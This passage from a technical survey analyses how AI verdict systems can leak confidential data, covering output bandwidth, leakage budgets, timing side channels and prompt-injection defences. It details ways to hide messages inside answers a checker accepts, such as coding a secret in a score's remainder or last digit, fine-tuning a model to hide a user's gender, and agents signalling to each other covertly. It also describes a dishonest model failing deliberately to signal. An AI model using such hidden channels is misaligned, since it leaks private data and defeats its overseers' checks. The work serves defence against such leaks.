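Their experiments covered seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract hidden instructions, provoke harmful replies, or recover text the researchers had made a model forget. The attacker saw either the answer alone or the answer along with the model's written reasoning, the probabilities it gave to its words, or both. The researchers then trained another language model to estimate how much information these signals held about whether an attack had succeeded.

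For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. On a log-log plot, the slope was between −0.97 and −1.03 for every model, where −1 would be exact inverse proportion. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Adding word probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and adding the full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. Attacks that only reworded a fixed set of prompts showed no such pattern, because they did not use the extra information.

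These results support withholding everything except the agreed answer, although they measure the success of attacks and don't directly measure leakage from a verdict. The attacks that elicit harmful replies don't involve confidential data at all. If a compliance system also reported its confidence to six decimal places, that number could take about a million values and so carry nearly 20 bits, more than the rest of the report.

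### Ranking output types by capacity

Some AI agents already consider an output's capacity when deciding what to do with it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels the data an agent handles to record who may read it and whether it came from a trusted source. Before the agent takes an action such as sending an email, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy.

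Once an agent reads an untrusted web page, everything it writes afterwards might reflect instructions hidden in that page, so FIDES would have to label all of it untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES follows Willison's proposal and has an isolated model read the page instead. The main model sends the isolated model a question and a required answer type, which constrained decoding enforces.

FIDES adds a value's type to its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry. A yes/no value ranks lowest, followed by a choice from a fixed list, and free text ranks highest because it has no limit. A policy can then allow an agent to act on a yes/no answer from an untrusted page, which can carry at most one bit of influence, but not on free text from the same page.

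Costa and colleagues mainly wanted to stop prompt injection, so they limited what flows from outside text into the agent. The compliance check must instead keep information in the records from flowing to the outside. In both cases, the number of possible outputs limits how much information can get through. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing prompt injection, FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies. It also remained useful under these restrictions, completing 8% more tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o than a simpler agent under the same kind of policy checks.

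The ranking does not account for answers that accumulate. FIDES labels a combination of two items with the lowest type that covers both, so two yes/no values together still count as a yes/no value, even though they can carry two bits. An agent that extracted twenty yes/no values could single out one record in a million without changing the type label. The formal guarantee also covers only data that the agent passes on directly, so someone who can watch which tools the agent uses, or when, might still learn something from its decisions.

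### Charging answers to a leakage budget

A leakage budget sets a limit, in advance, on the total number of bits that may leave. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents ADLER, a system that keeps a running count of those bits. It lets people get help from a powerful cloud model without uploading their documents. A small model on the user's device reads the documents, the cloud model sees only what the user approves, and the two produce an answer together. Whoever runs the cloud model could receive any leaked information.

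Two models working together can leak secrets that never appear in the answer. In one common method, a small model drafts the next few words and a cloud model accepts or rejects them. Yuan and colleagues tested this method by hiding a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents and asking for the code in half of them. The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of the 48 sessions that asked for it, the full code reached the cloud in a rejected draft.

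ADLER prevents such leaks by sending the cloud nothing from the device except the answer so far. The account, called a leakage ledger, limits what the answer itself can reveal. For each token, the device starts with probabilities based only on the cloud model's reply. It shifts them towards tokens that the private documents support, and the ledger adds the size of the shift to a total. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely and the documents make "yes" certain, the ledger adds one bit. When the total reaches the budget, the device stops shifting the probabilities, so the documents don't influence the rest of the answer.

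The ledger is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. With a budget of β nats, the mutual information between the documents and everything the cloud receives can be at most β. Budgets add up, so ten answers about the same document can release ten times as much as one. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one ledger for each document.

For short secrets, this guarantee is far weaker than a hard limit of the same size on the number of possible outputs. A budget of 4 nats limits the chance of guessing a six-digit code only to 34%. A fixed format with 54 possible answers can also carry just under 4 nats, but it limits the chance to 54 in a million. The limits differ because the ledger controls an average, as mutual information does in Smith's example of the two programs. An answer could reveal the whole code about a third of the time and nothing otherwise, and still stay within budget. Limiting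 the chance of a correct guess to one in a thousand would require a budget of 0.006 nats.

The audit gave better results than this worst case. Without a budget, 46 of the 48 answers to direct requests contained the code. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats, none did. The theory does not guarantee the result at 16 nats, because a six-digit code contains only 13.8 nats. No version of ADLER sent the code to the cloud outside the answer. The evidence for this is stronger, because Yuan and colleagues proved that the cloud receives nothing beyond the answer and reconstructed all 57,372 recorded exchanges from the answers and the cloud's own data. Neither the proof nor the audit covers timing.

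A tight budget can make the system useless. The researchers tested it on school mathematics problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud model. A small model alone solved 41% of them, ADLER without a budget solved 83%, and uploading the full problems gave 92%. But ADLER's answers were counted as leaking an average of 72 nats, or 104 bits. With a budget of 16 nats, accuracy fell to about 2%, no better than the cloud model could do without the numbers. A budget of 64 nats recovered about two-thirds of the gain. Having the cloud model write a program that the device ran on the real numbers solved 69% and leaked nothing. Where a task allows this approach, it may be better than any budget.

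*MNC* (2026), a system for AI agents that exchange messages about private data, shows a milder trade-off between task success and leakage. Loosening its budget raised the share of successful tasks from 42% to 57%, while leakage to the most effective attacker rose from 0.012 to 0.048 on the paper's scale. Doubling the looser budget increased leakage further without improving success, so testing is needed to find a budget that is neither too tight nor too generous.

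The compliance check has an advantage over these systems, because one report can't carry more than 12.24 bits (about 8.5 nats). Its ledger can also be much simpler. The company can count every report as the full 12.24 bits and stop when the total reaches the budget. Since this count doesn't depend on the reports' contents, the stopping date reveals nothing about them.

A budget of 100 bits would allow only eight full reports. If the regulator accepted the verdict alone, the same budget would allow 63 verdicts, enough for more than a year of weekly checks. If different regulators might share their reports, the company would have to count them all against one budget. It also couldn't reset the budget each January for information that stays in the records, such as a customer's name, because the regulator keeps the old answers.

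## Hidden encoding in the choice among acceptable answers

The output bandwidth counts every answer that the format allows, but a sender that wants to avoid suspicion can use only the answers that a checker would accept as correct for the given input. These answers form the acceptable set. If the company's records show a clear breach and any score from 66 to 76 is fair, the set includes 68 and 71 but not 12. The size of the set, which changes with the records, determines how much a sender can hide without giving a visibly wrong answer.

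### One right answer or several

*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) describes a system much like the compliance check. A language model runs inside a trusted execution environment, reads someone's private data and returns a signed claim about them, called a credential. A shopping site could use one to learn that a reviewer knows a lot about electronics without seeing what the reviewer has bought.

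One of the researchers' test credentials states whether a particular item appears in a list of purchases. This question has one right answer, so a sender that wants to look honest can hide log₂ 1 = 0 bits in it. Another credential rates the person's familiarity with electronics from 1 to 10. Nobody has a record of the true rating, so the researchers used the answers of three leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) as the reference. The three models disagreed by one or two points about the same purchases. A checker who accepts any rating in that range leaves the sender two or three answers to choose from.

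Breckenridge and colleagues point out that ordinary software could search the list of purchases as well as an AI model could. This is a problem for verdict systems because the questions that most need an AI model's judgement tend to leave the most room for hiding information. One exception is finding a particular clause in ten thousand badly scanned contracts.

A single right answer also helps only if the checker rejects every other answer. When the researchers asked for the highest price in a list of 50 purchases, the best small model they tested was right 83% of the time. If a company tolerates such honest mistakes, wrong prices become acceptable answers too.

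Scores also vary when they carry no hidden message. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models rated the same response ten times with different random seeds. At least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent score. If the company reran the compliance check and got 68 instead of 71, it would have no particular reason to suspect a hidden message.

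### Borderline verdicts and overlapping reasons

Verdicts can also leave a choice among acceptable answers. Suppose the rule requires companies to report accidents "promptly" and the company took nine days. One competent assessor might call this compliant, another non-compliant, and a third might say the rule is too vague to tell. Because all three verdicts are acceptable, the verdict field can carry 1.58 hidden bits, its entire bandwidth.

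An "undetermined" option gives the sender another answer to choose from unless a rule specifies when to use it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study rating tasks with this problem. They let raters select every rating they find reasonable and call the result a response set, which is close to an acceptable set. For a yes/no question, they suggest adding "Maybe" and instructing raters always to select it when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

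The same instruction would cut the nine-day case from three acceptable verdicts to one. But assessors can also disagree about whether a case is doubtful, so records near that new boundary would still have two acceptable verdicts. Such a rule reduces the number of cases with a choice but doesn't eliminate them.

Reason codes overlap in a more ordinary way. If one code means "Records incomplete" and another means "Invoices missing", a company that has lost its invoices fits both. When the fields can vary independently, the number of acceptable answers is the product of the choices in each field:

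| Records | Fair verdicts | Fair scores | Fair codes | Acceptable answers | Bits available for hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every field has one right value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear breach, two matching codes | 1 | 11 | 2 | 22 | 4.46 |
| Borderline case, three matching codes | 3 | 21 | 3 | 189 | 7.56 |
| Nobody checks the answer | 3 | 101 | 16 | 4,848 | 12.24 |

The company can't judge its risk from the format alone, because the same form can carry more than seven hidden bits for one set of records and none for another.

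### At least log₂ M bits

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information AI agents can leak by sending each other covert signals. If M answers are all valid, and the agents can use the choice among them to signal equally likely states with almost no errors, the leak is at least log₂ M bits. The sender and receiver number the valid answers from 0 to M − 1, and the sender gives the answer whose number matches its message. A correctness test can't prevent this, because every valid answer passes. The bound describes what a capable sender could do, but a model that isn't trying to signal may leak far less.

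In the compliance check, the regulator can read the hidden message without seeing the records or knowing which scores were fair, as long as the fair scores are 11 consecutive whole numbers. The regulator divides the score by 11 and takes the remainder, which is the message. Any 11 consecutive whole numbers give each remainder from 0 to 10 exactly once, so the sender can always find a fair score with the remainder it wants. If the fair scores run from 66 to 76, a score of 70 sends the number 4 and a score of 71 sends the number 5. The hidden message takes up 3.46 of the score's 6.66 bits, leaving at most 3.20 bits for the approximate level of risk, which the regulator is entitled to know.

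Less regular sets of acceptable answers require a better code. Munuera and Barbier (2011), in *Wet paper codes and the dual distance in steganography*, analyse a method for hiding messages in images when the sender can alter only some positions and the receiver doesn't know which. For example, suppose the company has three subsidiaries and each report scores all three. The receiver writes 1 for an odd score and 0 for an even one, and calls the results a, b and c. The first hidden bit is 1 if a + c is odd, and the second is 1 if b + c is odd.

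Now suppose the second subsidiary's only fair score is 100, while the first could get 61, 62 or 63 and the third 36, 37 or 38. To send "10", the sender reports 61, 100 and 36. To send "11", it reports 62, 100 and 37. The sender can hide two bits whichever one of the three scores is fixed, and the receiver doesn't need to know which one it was. Munuera and Barbier calculate that, with long random codes, a sender can hide about 1.6 fewer bits than the number of free positions, so the hidden message is only slightly shorter than it could be if the receiver knew which positions were free.

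A sender that always stays within the acceptable set can send at most log₂ M hidden bits. *Steganographic Codes* uses a similar measure for hiding messages in other data: the maximum entropy of the altered version, given the original, under a limit on distortion. Here, the checker's tolerance acts as the distortion limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proves the corresponding limit on guessing. The chance that a random n-bit secret gets past the checker and reaches the receiver intact is at most the number of responses that would pass, divided by 2ⁿ. By the same reasoning, 22 acceptable answers limit the chance of learning a six-digit code to 22 in a million, compared with about 0.5% for the full format.

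### Senders willing to give wrong answers

The log₂ M limit does not apply to a sender that is willing to give false answers. It can use the full output bandwidth, so one false report is enough to identify a merger target among 4,000 listed companies, whereas a sender limited to 22 acceptable answers per report would need three.

In free text, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes, a token that fails verification could have been any token in the vocabulary, so it can carry up to log₂(vocabulary size) bits. Detecting the token afterwards may expose the sender, but the receiver already has the information.

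Spot checks are therefore weak protection for short secrets. Tailor gives the chance that an audit misses every invalid record as (1 − f)ᵐ, where f is the invalid share and m is the number of records checked at random. If one report in twenty is invalid and the company checks ten, it has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. To ensure that a sender chooses only acceptable answers, the company has to check every report before release.

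### Hiding gender in an expertise score

Even when an output has room for a hidden message, a model may not be able to learn to use it. Breckenridge and colleagues tested whether a model could, using the expertise credential. Their attacker will receive the credentials and can fine-tune the model, or train it further, on examples the attacker chooses.

In their formal setup, x is a user's private data, T(x) is a sensitive yes/no fact about that user, and f*(x) is the set of acceptable answers. The attacker assembles training examples, each pairing some data x with an answer y′ from f*(x). The attacker then sees the fine-tuned model's answer, y, for one randomly chosen user. The attack succeeds if y is in f*(x) and the attacker correctly states T(x).

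The answer must be acceptable because users can inspect a credential before sharing it. The training examples must also be acceptable because the researchers assume the training data and the resulting model are public, so an auditor could look for obviously false examples.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and real customers' Amazon purchases. For this test, the researchers widened the expertise scale to 0 to 100. They accepted any score within 5 points of the original model's score, which usually allowed 11 scores, enough to encode 3.46 hidden bits.

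The attack was meant to send one bit, in the last digit of the score. The training scores ended in 5 if the sensitive fact was true and in 0 if it was false. For example, if the original model gave a score of 62, the training score was 65 for a man and 60 for a woman. An acceptable score always exists, because every whole number from 0 to 100 is within 5 of a score ending in 0 and of one ending in 5.

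The researchers tried to leak two attributes. One was the user's gender, which always appeared at the start of the model's input. The other was whether the user had bought a Labubu doll, a collectible toy that stood in for any purchase a person might want to keep private. They inserted the doll purchases at random points in the purchase histories. Users split evenly on both attributes, so a blind guess would be right half the time.

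For each attribute, they fine-tuned one model on 1,000 users with between 1 and 100 purchases each. For comparison, they also trained models to ignore the tolerance and output the attribute itself, as 0 or 1. The ranges below cover purchase histories of different lengths, and the last column converts the results to bits:

| Attribute | What the model learned to output | Attacker's accuracy | Bits per score |
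|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | The attribute itself | 97–100% | 0.81–1 |
| Doll purchase | The attribute itself | 85–95% | 0.39–0.71 |
| Gender | An acceptable score with a coded last digit | 55–65% | 0.007–0.07 |
| Doll purchase | An acceptable score with a coded last digit | 45–55% | About 0 |

The tolerance reduced an almost perfect leak of gender to a weak hint, and left the doll purchase close to chance.

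### Converting accuracy to bits

As with the noisy hint about the merger, an output that lets an attacker guess an evenly split attribute with accuracy p carries at least 1 − h(p) bits about it, where h is the binary entropy. At 60% accuracy, h is 0.971, so the minimum leak is about 0.03 bits. Accuracy can make a weak leak look substantial because random guessing already achieves 50%. Reducing accuracy from 100% to 60% cuts the minimum leak by 97%.

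The formula gives a minimum for the leak because it treats mistakes as equally common in both groups. Suppose the score ended in 5 for one man in five and never for a woman. An attacker who guessed "man" only on seeing a 5 would be right about all the women and a fifth of the men, which is 60% overall. But the leak would be 0.11 bits, almost four times the formula's minimum, and the attacker would be certain about the men it identified.

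The formula also changes when an attribute is unevenly split. If two-thirds of users are women, an attacker who always guesses "woman" is right 67% of the time without seeing any scores. The attribute's entropy, which is 0.92 bits for a two-thirds split, then replaces the 1 in the formula.

### Voting over many scores

A hint of 0.03 bits is nearly useless alone, but an attacker who receives many scores about the same person can take a majority vote. If each reading has an independent chance of being right, the required numbers are roughly as follows:

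| Accuracy of one reading | Scores needed for 95% accuracy | Scores needed for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 30 | 60 |
| 60% | 70 | 135 |
| 55% | 270 | 540 |

According to Tailor, the number of samples needed to detect a weak signal grows, as a general rule, with the inverse square of the advantage over chance, so halving the advantage from 10 points to 5 roughly quadruples the number. In the compliance check, collecting 70 scores would take ten weeks with daily reports or almost six years with monthly ones. Breckenridge and colleagues also warn that leakage accumulates when many credentials draw on the same private data.

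Voting works only if the errors in each report are independent. If the model always gives the same records the same score, a hundred reports on unchanged records count as one vote. Random sampling only partly solves this problem for the attacker, because a language model often gives the same score when it rates the same material again.

Errors can also persist when the scores change. Suppose the hidden digit is right 70% of the time for half the companies and no better than a coin toss for the other half. A single reading is then right 60% of the time on average. With enough votes, the attacker will be almost certain about the first half but still guessing about the second, so its overall accuracy can't rise above 75%. If the model instead always encoded the secret correctly for 60% of companies and always wrongly for the rest, voting wouldn't help.

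The πCreds accuracy figures come from single scores for different users, so they don't show which of these patterns applies. The table of votes therefore shows a worst case for the user, given the measured accuracy of one reading.

Repeating the same error can serve as a defence. *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026) proposes choosing online adverts with a sealed model that runs in the user's browser and outputs only a label describing the user. A small trusted program randomly changes some labels before websites see them. It keeps the random choice fixed, so a website that asks repeatedly gets the same error each time and can't average it away.

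### Why stronger attacks are likely

Breckenridge and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve and warn against treating them as strong evidence of privacy, partly because they tested a fairly simple attack. With few valid scores, encoding even one bit requires a comparatively large change in the model's behaviour, which is hard to teach by fine-tuning. Another reason is that the doll result may partly reflect the model's difficulty in noticing one purchase at an arbitrary position. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same base model learned to report the doll purchase openly with 85–95% accuracy.

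The training was also light, with only a thousand examples to teach the model two judgements at once and a low learning rate for this kind of fine-tuning. More data or longer training might produce a much better channel without changing which answers are acceptable.

An older experiment in *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz, 2021) supports this suspicion. The researchers trained image classifiers on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. Each classifier returned one number between 0 and 1, the probability that the person was smiling. The training rewarded outputs close to 0 or 1 for one gender and outputs nearer 0.5 for the other. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.75 both mean "smiling", but the difference reveals the person's gender.

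An attacker could identify gender from that one number with 94% accuracy, while accuracy at detecting smiles fell only from 92.2% to 91.7%. Since about two-thirds of the people in the training photographs were women, 94% accuracy meant a leak of roughly 0.6 bits, about twenty times the leak at 60% accuracy in the expertise test. An attacker using an ordinary smile classifier's output could reach only 68% accuracy, barely better than always guessing "woman".

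Malekzadeh and colleagues showed that a single number can carry a secret reliably while the answer to the agreed question stays almost as accurate. But they could train the whole classifier to hide the secret, and a user who checked only whether the output was above or below 0.5 would accept a wide range of numbers. Their result therefore doesn't show that a language model could hide gender equally well within 5 points of an expertise score.

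They also describe a simpler attack for suppliers who can choose the classifier's design. The supplier trains one classifier for smiles and another for gender, rounds each result to 0 or 1, and adds them with weights of, say, 0.8 and 0.2. The four possible totals (0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1) reveal both attributes. A supplier of an expertise credential could similarly compute the score honestly and then change its last digit to encode the user's gender. This would take a few lines of code and reveal gender with close to 100% accuracy while keeping the score within the tolerance.

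Breckenridge and colleagues exclude such designs by requiring a known base model and public fine-tuning data, and they expect an attacker with full control of the model to be only modestly stronger. That expectation seems too optimistic for the last-digit channel. A company that can't inspect how the scores are produced should plan for a leak of log₂ M bits per report, whatever accuracy the fine-tuned models reached.

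### Expressiveness against privacy

The researchers conclude more broadly that making a credential more expressive makes it more useful but also widens its covert channel. A coarser scale leaves fewer acceptable scores but gives the recipient less information. Adding a written justification gives the recipient more information, but it also gives the sender many small choices of wording. A sentence with twenty places where either of two words would do equally well can hide 20 bits, more than the entire compliance report. The TrojanStego attack uses this kind of freedom, and Breckenridge and colleagues expect similar attacks to become feasible if a credential includes free text.

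Tailor's experiments with small open models give some support to the idea that tasks with more choices leak more. A decoder's accuracy at recovering a hidden state exceeded that of the best blind guess by about 35 percentage points for planning and for negotiation, 13 for using software tools, and 4 for group decisions. But the difference was only 2 points for summarisation, which usually allows plenty of freedom in wording, so the number of options alone doesn't predict how much a particular system will leak.

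For the compliance check, the trade-off is hardest in borderline cases, where a regulator has the most reason to ask for an explanation and the set of acceptable answers is already at its largest before the model writes any explanation.

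## Timing, errors and silence as additional outputs

The counts so far cover only the fields of the report, but the regulator also sees when the report arrives, how long it is, whether the system fails or refuses, and anything the system does afterwards that is visible from outside. All of these belong to the output alphabet, even if the checker has approved every word of the answer.

Suppose the agreement permits only a yes or a no, but the system can release it in any of 60 one-second slots. The regulator can then distinguish 2 × 60 = 120 outputs, which can carry 6.9 bits instead of 1. The same multiplication applies to the compliance check:

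| What the regulator can tell apart | Possible outputs | Most bits per report |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or an error message | 3 | 1.58 |
| Yes or no, in any of 60 one-second slots | 120 | 6.91 |
| The full compliance report | 4,848 | 12.24 |
| The full report, in any of 60 one-second slots | 290,880 | 18.15 |
| The full report, at any second of an eight-hour day | About 140 million | 27.06 |

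In the last row, the arrival time can carry more information than the report. An unreliable network would make one-second slots hard to tell apart, but a sender could switch to wider ones. Even six ten-second slots would increase the information in a yes/no answer from 1 bit to 3.6.

### Bits per tick

Moskowitz and Kang classify covert channels by what varies. In a storage channel, the responses differ but all take the same time. In a timing channel, only the timing varies, as when a system always replies "request received" but after different delays. In a mixed channel, both the response and its timing vary, as in the yes/no answer with 60 slots.

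When signals take different amounts of time, the useful measure is the information per use divided by the mean time per use:

rate = I(X; Y) / E(T)

Here X is the signal sent, Y is what the receiver observes, and E(T) is the average time a signal takes. The capacity is the highest rate the sender can reach by choosing how often to use each signal.

Suppose a sender has two signals that the receiver never confuses, one taking 1 tick and the other 2. Using them equally often sends 1 bit every 1.5 ticks on average, or 0.667 bits a tick. The sender can do slightly better by favouring the quick signal. If a fraction p of the signals are the quick one, the rate is h(p)/(2 − p), where h is the binary entropy. This peaks at p ≈ 0.618, giving a capacity of about 0.69 bits a tick, with each signal carrying 0.96 bits and taking 1.38 ticks on average.

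Counting messages gives the same result. A message that fills exactly t ticks ends in either a quick signal or a slow one, so the number of such messages is N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2). This is the Fibonacci sequence, which grows by a factor of about 1.618 per tick, so the channel carries log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per tick.

The rate formula suits channels in which a long delay holds up the next signal. In a daily compliance check, a report that arrives an hour late doesn't postpone the next day's report, so the sender can use delays without sending fewer signals. The company should therefore count the time slots in which a report could arrive. Less frequent reports don't necessarily help, because a system that may report at any time in a month has more slots to choose from than one that must report each day.

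### Errors, refusals and missing reports

The compliance check will sometimes fail because a file won't open, the model refuses, or the checker rejects the answer. If the regulator learns which of ten possible errors occurred, a yes/no check has 12 possible outputs and can carry 3.6 bits.

A dishonest model can cause many of these failures on purpose. It could give a score of 250 whenever the records mention a merger, and the checker would correctly block the report. The regulator would learn of the merger from receiving no report that day.

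The company can keep errors from adding to the output alphabet by replacing every failed report with one standard answer, such as "undetermined" with a fixed score and reason code, and releasing it at the usual time. It can keep the details of the error in its own log. The drawback is that the regulator can't tell a damaged file from a difficult case.

Allowing only one acceptable answer doesn't completely close the channel. A sender that appears honest can fail deliberately, which gives it a second possible output and lets it send one bit. The company should therefore investigate failures, especially those it can't reproduce.

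Adding random failures would make deliberate ones harder to read, but it would also make honest operations fail much more often. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which an update goes ahead only if every user accepts it, so a user with secret data can send a bit by accepting or refusing. Suppose the designers make each user refuse at random 10% of the time. With 13 other users voting, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.15 bits per attempt. But an honest update, which needs all 15 users to accept, then takes almost five attempts on average.

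### What later actions reveal

A system can reveal a value without sending it if the value affects what the system does next. This is called an implicit flow. If the compliance system looks up a little-known company in a public register soon after reading the merger plans, whoever runs the register might guess the target.

FIDES, Microsoft's labelling system for AI agents, guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. This means that applying the same sequence of actions to two sets of data that differ only in their secrets must produce identical publicly visible effects. The guarantee does not cover implicit flows, so the secrets may still influence which sequence the agent chooses. Costa and colleagues also leave timing and the length of network packets outside their model.

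They considered a stronger property, noninterference, which would prevent secrets from affecting anything an outsider can see. They rejected it as too restrictive, because the agent would have to stop using tools with public effects once it had read anything confidential.

A system can also leak information through the order of its actions. If the compliance system has to look up five suppliers in the register, it can do so in 120 different orders, so its choice of order can carry 6.9 bits, as many as the yes/no answer with 60 slots. Every lookup would be legitimate and contain nothing secret.

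Similar problems affect CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection by Debenedetti and colleagues that checks each tool call against a policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a program that fetches a harmless web page as many times as a secret number specifies. Anyone with access to the website's log can learn the number by counting the visits. Another program might fail only if the secret meets some condition, so each run reveals one bit. An attacker who could change the condition between runs could find the secret by binary search.

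Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, recommend limiting the number of repeated calls or combining them into one request. They also recommend replacing error interruptions with ordinary return values and making success and failure take the same time. They report no tests of these measures. A simpler option for the compliance system is to copy the whole register onto the isolated machine before the check begins.

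*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a system's pattern of work reveals when nobody is trying to leak information. Teams of two to five AI agents worked on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis, clinical reasoning and bug fixing. An observer recorded only the times, sizes and directions of the encrypted packets between the agents and their language model. A classifier trained on this traffic identified the kind of task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

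Padding the packets would not have been enough to hide the task. Without knowing how much data was sent, the classifier still identified the task correctly 54–59% of the time from features such as timing, pauses and the direction of traffic. The agents all used the same small model, so the differences came from the work itself. But the observer had labelled examples of all ten kinds of task, and would probably do worse on unfamiliar ones.

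### Reading a verdict from its length or delay

Traffic patterns are side channels that can leak information even if the model and its supplier are honest. They also expose the answer to people not meant to receive it. Common encryption methods hide the text of a message but not its length. "Compliant" has 9 characters, "undetermined" has 12 and "non-compliant" has 13, so an eavesdropper could identify an encrypted verdict by its size. The company can prevent this by padding every report to the same length before encrypting it.

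Response time can also reveal a verdict. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, asked language models to sort texts into two classes and explain each choice. The explanations tended to be longer for one class than for the other, and longer explanations took more time because models write one token at a time. An attacker who had previously tested the same service could therefore guess the class from the total response time.

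This attack succeeded about 75% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o over the internet, compared with 50% by chance. The prompts in that test contained examples that exaggerated the difference in length. With balanced examples, an attacker who knew exactly how many tokens a smaller model, Gemma2-9B, had produced averaged 63–67%.

The researchers then asked for explanations of exactly 60 words. This reduced the success of an attacker who could count tokens from 88% to 62% against GPT-4o, but success against Gemma stayed at about 80%. Instructing the model is therefore an unreliable defence. Ordinary software can pad the output and delay its release without relying on the model to follow an instruction.

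In the compliance check, the regulator receives the verdict but could also learn something from the delay. If the model writes private working before it answers, a long wait might reveal that the case was close.

Longer answers reveal more, especially when a service streams them as the model writes. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could tell that someone was asking about the legality of money laundering. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of the question, each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets and tested them on versions of the question they hadn't seen.

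The attack worked well on most of the models. McDonald and Bar Or extrapolated from much smaller samples to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms. The data predate fixes that OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced between August and October 2025.

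The researchers tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they found unusually hard to protect. The scores below combine how many target conversations the attack finds with how many of its alarms are correct, and 100% would be perfect:

| Defence | Attack score without it | Attack score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
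| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Inserting dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked much better for most of the other models. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that this is partly because an eavesdropper who sees several tokens in one packet can learn only their combined length. The company can batch an entire compliance report into one padded message with almost no downside, because nobody needs to watch the report appear word by word. An eavesdropper could then observe only when the message arrives.

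### Holding every answer until a fixed time

The company can remove that last difference by releasing every report at, say, 5 p.m., using a clock that the model can't influence. Reports that are finished early then have to wait. The deadline has to allow for the slowest check, because a late report is an additional output. This is easy if the check takes twenty minutes and the report is due once a day.

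Rounding the release time is less effective. If the system releases each report at the next full hour, it still has 24 possible release times a day, which can carry 4.6 bits. An honest check can also leak this way, since a small difference in the records could make it finish after the hour and delay the report until the next one.

Timing is much harder to hide in services that have to respond within seconds. Many save the results of processing recent prompts in a cache, so that a prompt with the same opening gets a faster reply. If customers share the cache, one customer can submit a text and use the response time to find out whether another customer recently sent it.

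Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, showed that delaying the fast reply does not solve this problem. When the system skips work on one request, the requests queued behind it also finish sooner. An attacker can therefore submit the suspected text followed by a few other requests, and time those other requests instead. Sun and Xiao measured the attacker's advantage, defined as the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance of answering "cached" when it isn't. Even with the suspected text's own response time perfectly disguised, the advantage was 0.96 to 0.99 out of a possible 1.

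Random delays helped only when they were very long. On an otherwise idle system, they had to average 9 to 16 times the time saved to reduce the advantage to 0.1. This added 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to each response, depending on the attack.

*Mirage* (2026) describes a defence that delays responses to suspicious requests until at least the 97th percentile of normal uncached response times. Aiming for the average would cause less delay, but lower-overhead methods of imitating normal timing left detectable differences among the slowest responses. The defence also holds related replies together and releases them in random order, because the order of arrival can show which text matched.

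Even a fixed schedule can leak if it is too tight. Sun and Xiao tested a processor that released the results of each step at a set deadline. With a 2% margin of spare time per step, the attacker's advantage was 0.55, because the processor ran faster after being idle and missed fewer deadlines. A 5% margin hid the difference in one test, but leaks appeared at several margins between 3% and 7% in a repeat. The release timer also ran late, by an amount that varied by about ten microseconds depending on how long the processor had been idle.

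The compliance check can allow hours of spare time and put the release clock on a separate machine. The company should also keep the regulator's other work off the computer that reads the records. Otherwise the regulator could infer how busy the machine was by timing its own jobs, as in Lampson's original example of a subtle leak.

The regulator will want to know that its request arrived, so acknowledgements need similar care. Moskowitz and Kang propose a buffer called the pump, which stores each incoming message and acknowledges it for the recipient. The pump delays each acknowledgement by a random amount based on the recipient's average response time over recent messages. The sender gets confirmation without seeing how quickly the protected system handled that message.

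### Gateways and shielding around data centres

Two proposals from 2026 apply these defences to whole data centres so that an inspector can verify that the owner runs only permitted AI work, as an international agreement might require. The suspected sender here is the owner, who might try to smuggle out the results of forbidden work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that handles all traffic entering or leaving the data centre. The gateway records a short fingerprint of the data, so that the owner's copy can later be checked against it. It also overwrites unused or freely chosen fields in the packet headers. If a field has to be random, the owner and the inspector both contribute to its value, for the same reason that a signer and a checker might share control of a signature's nonce.

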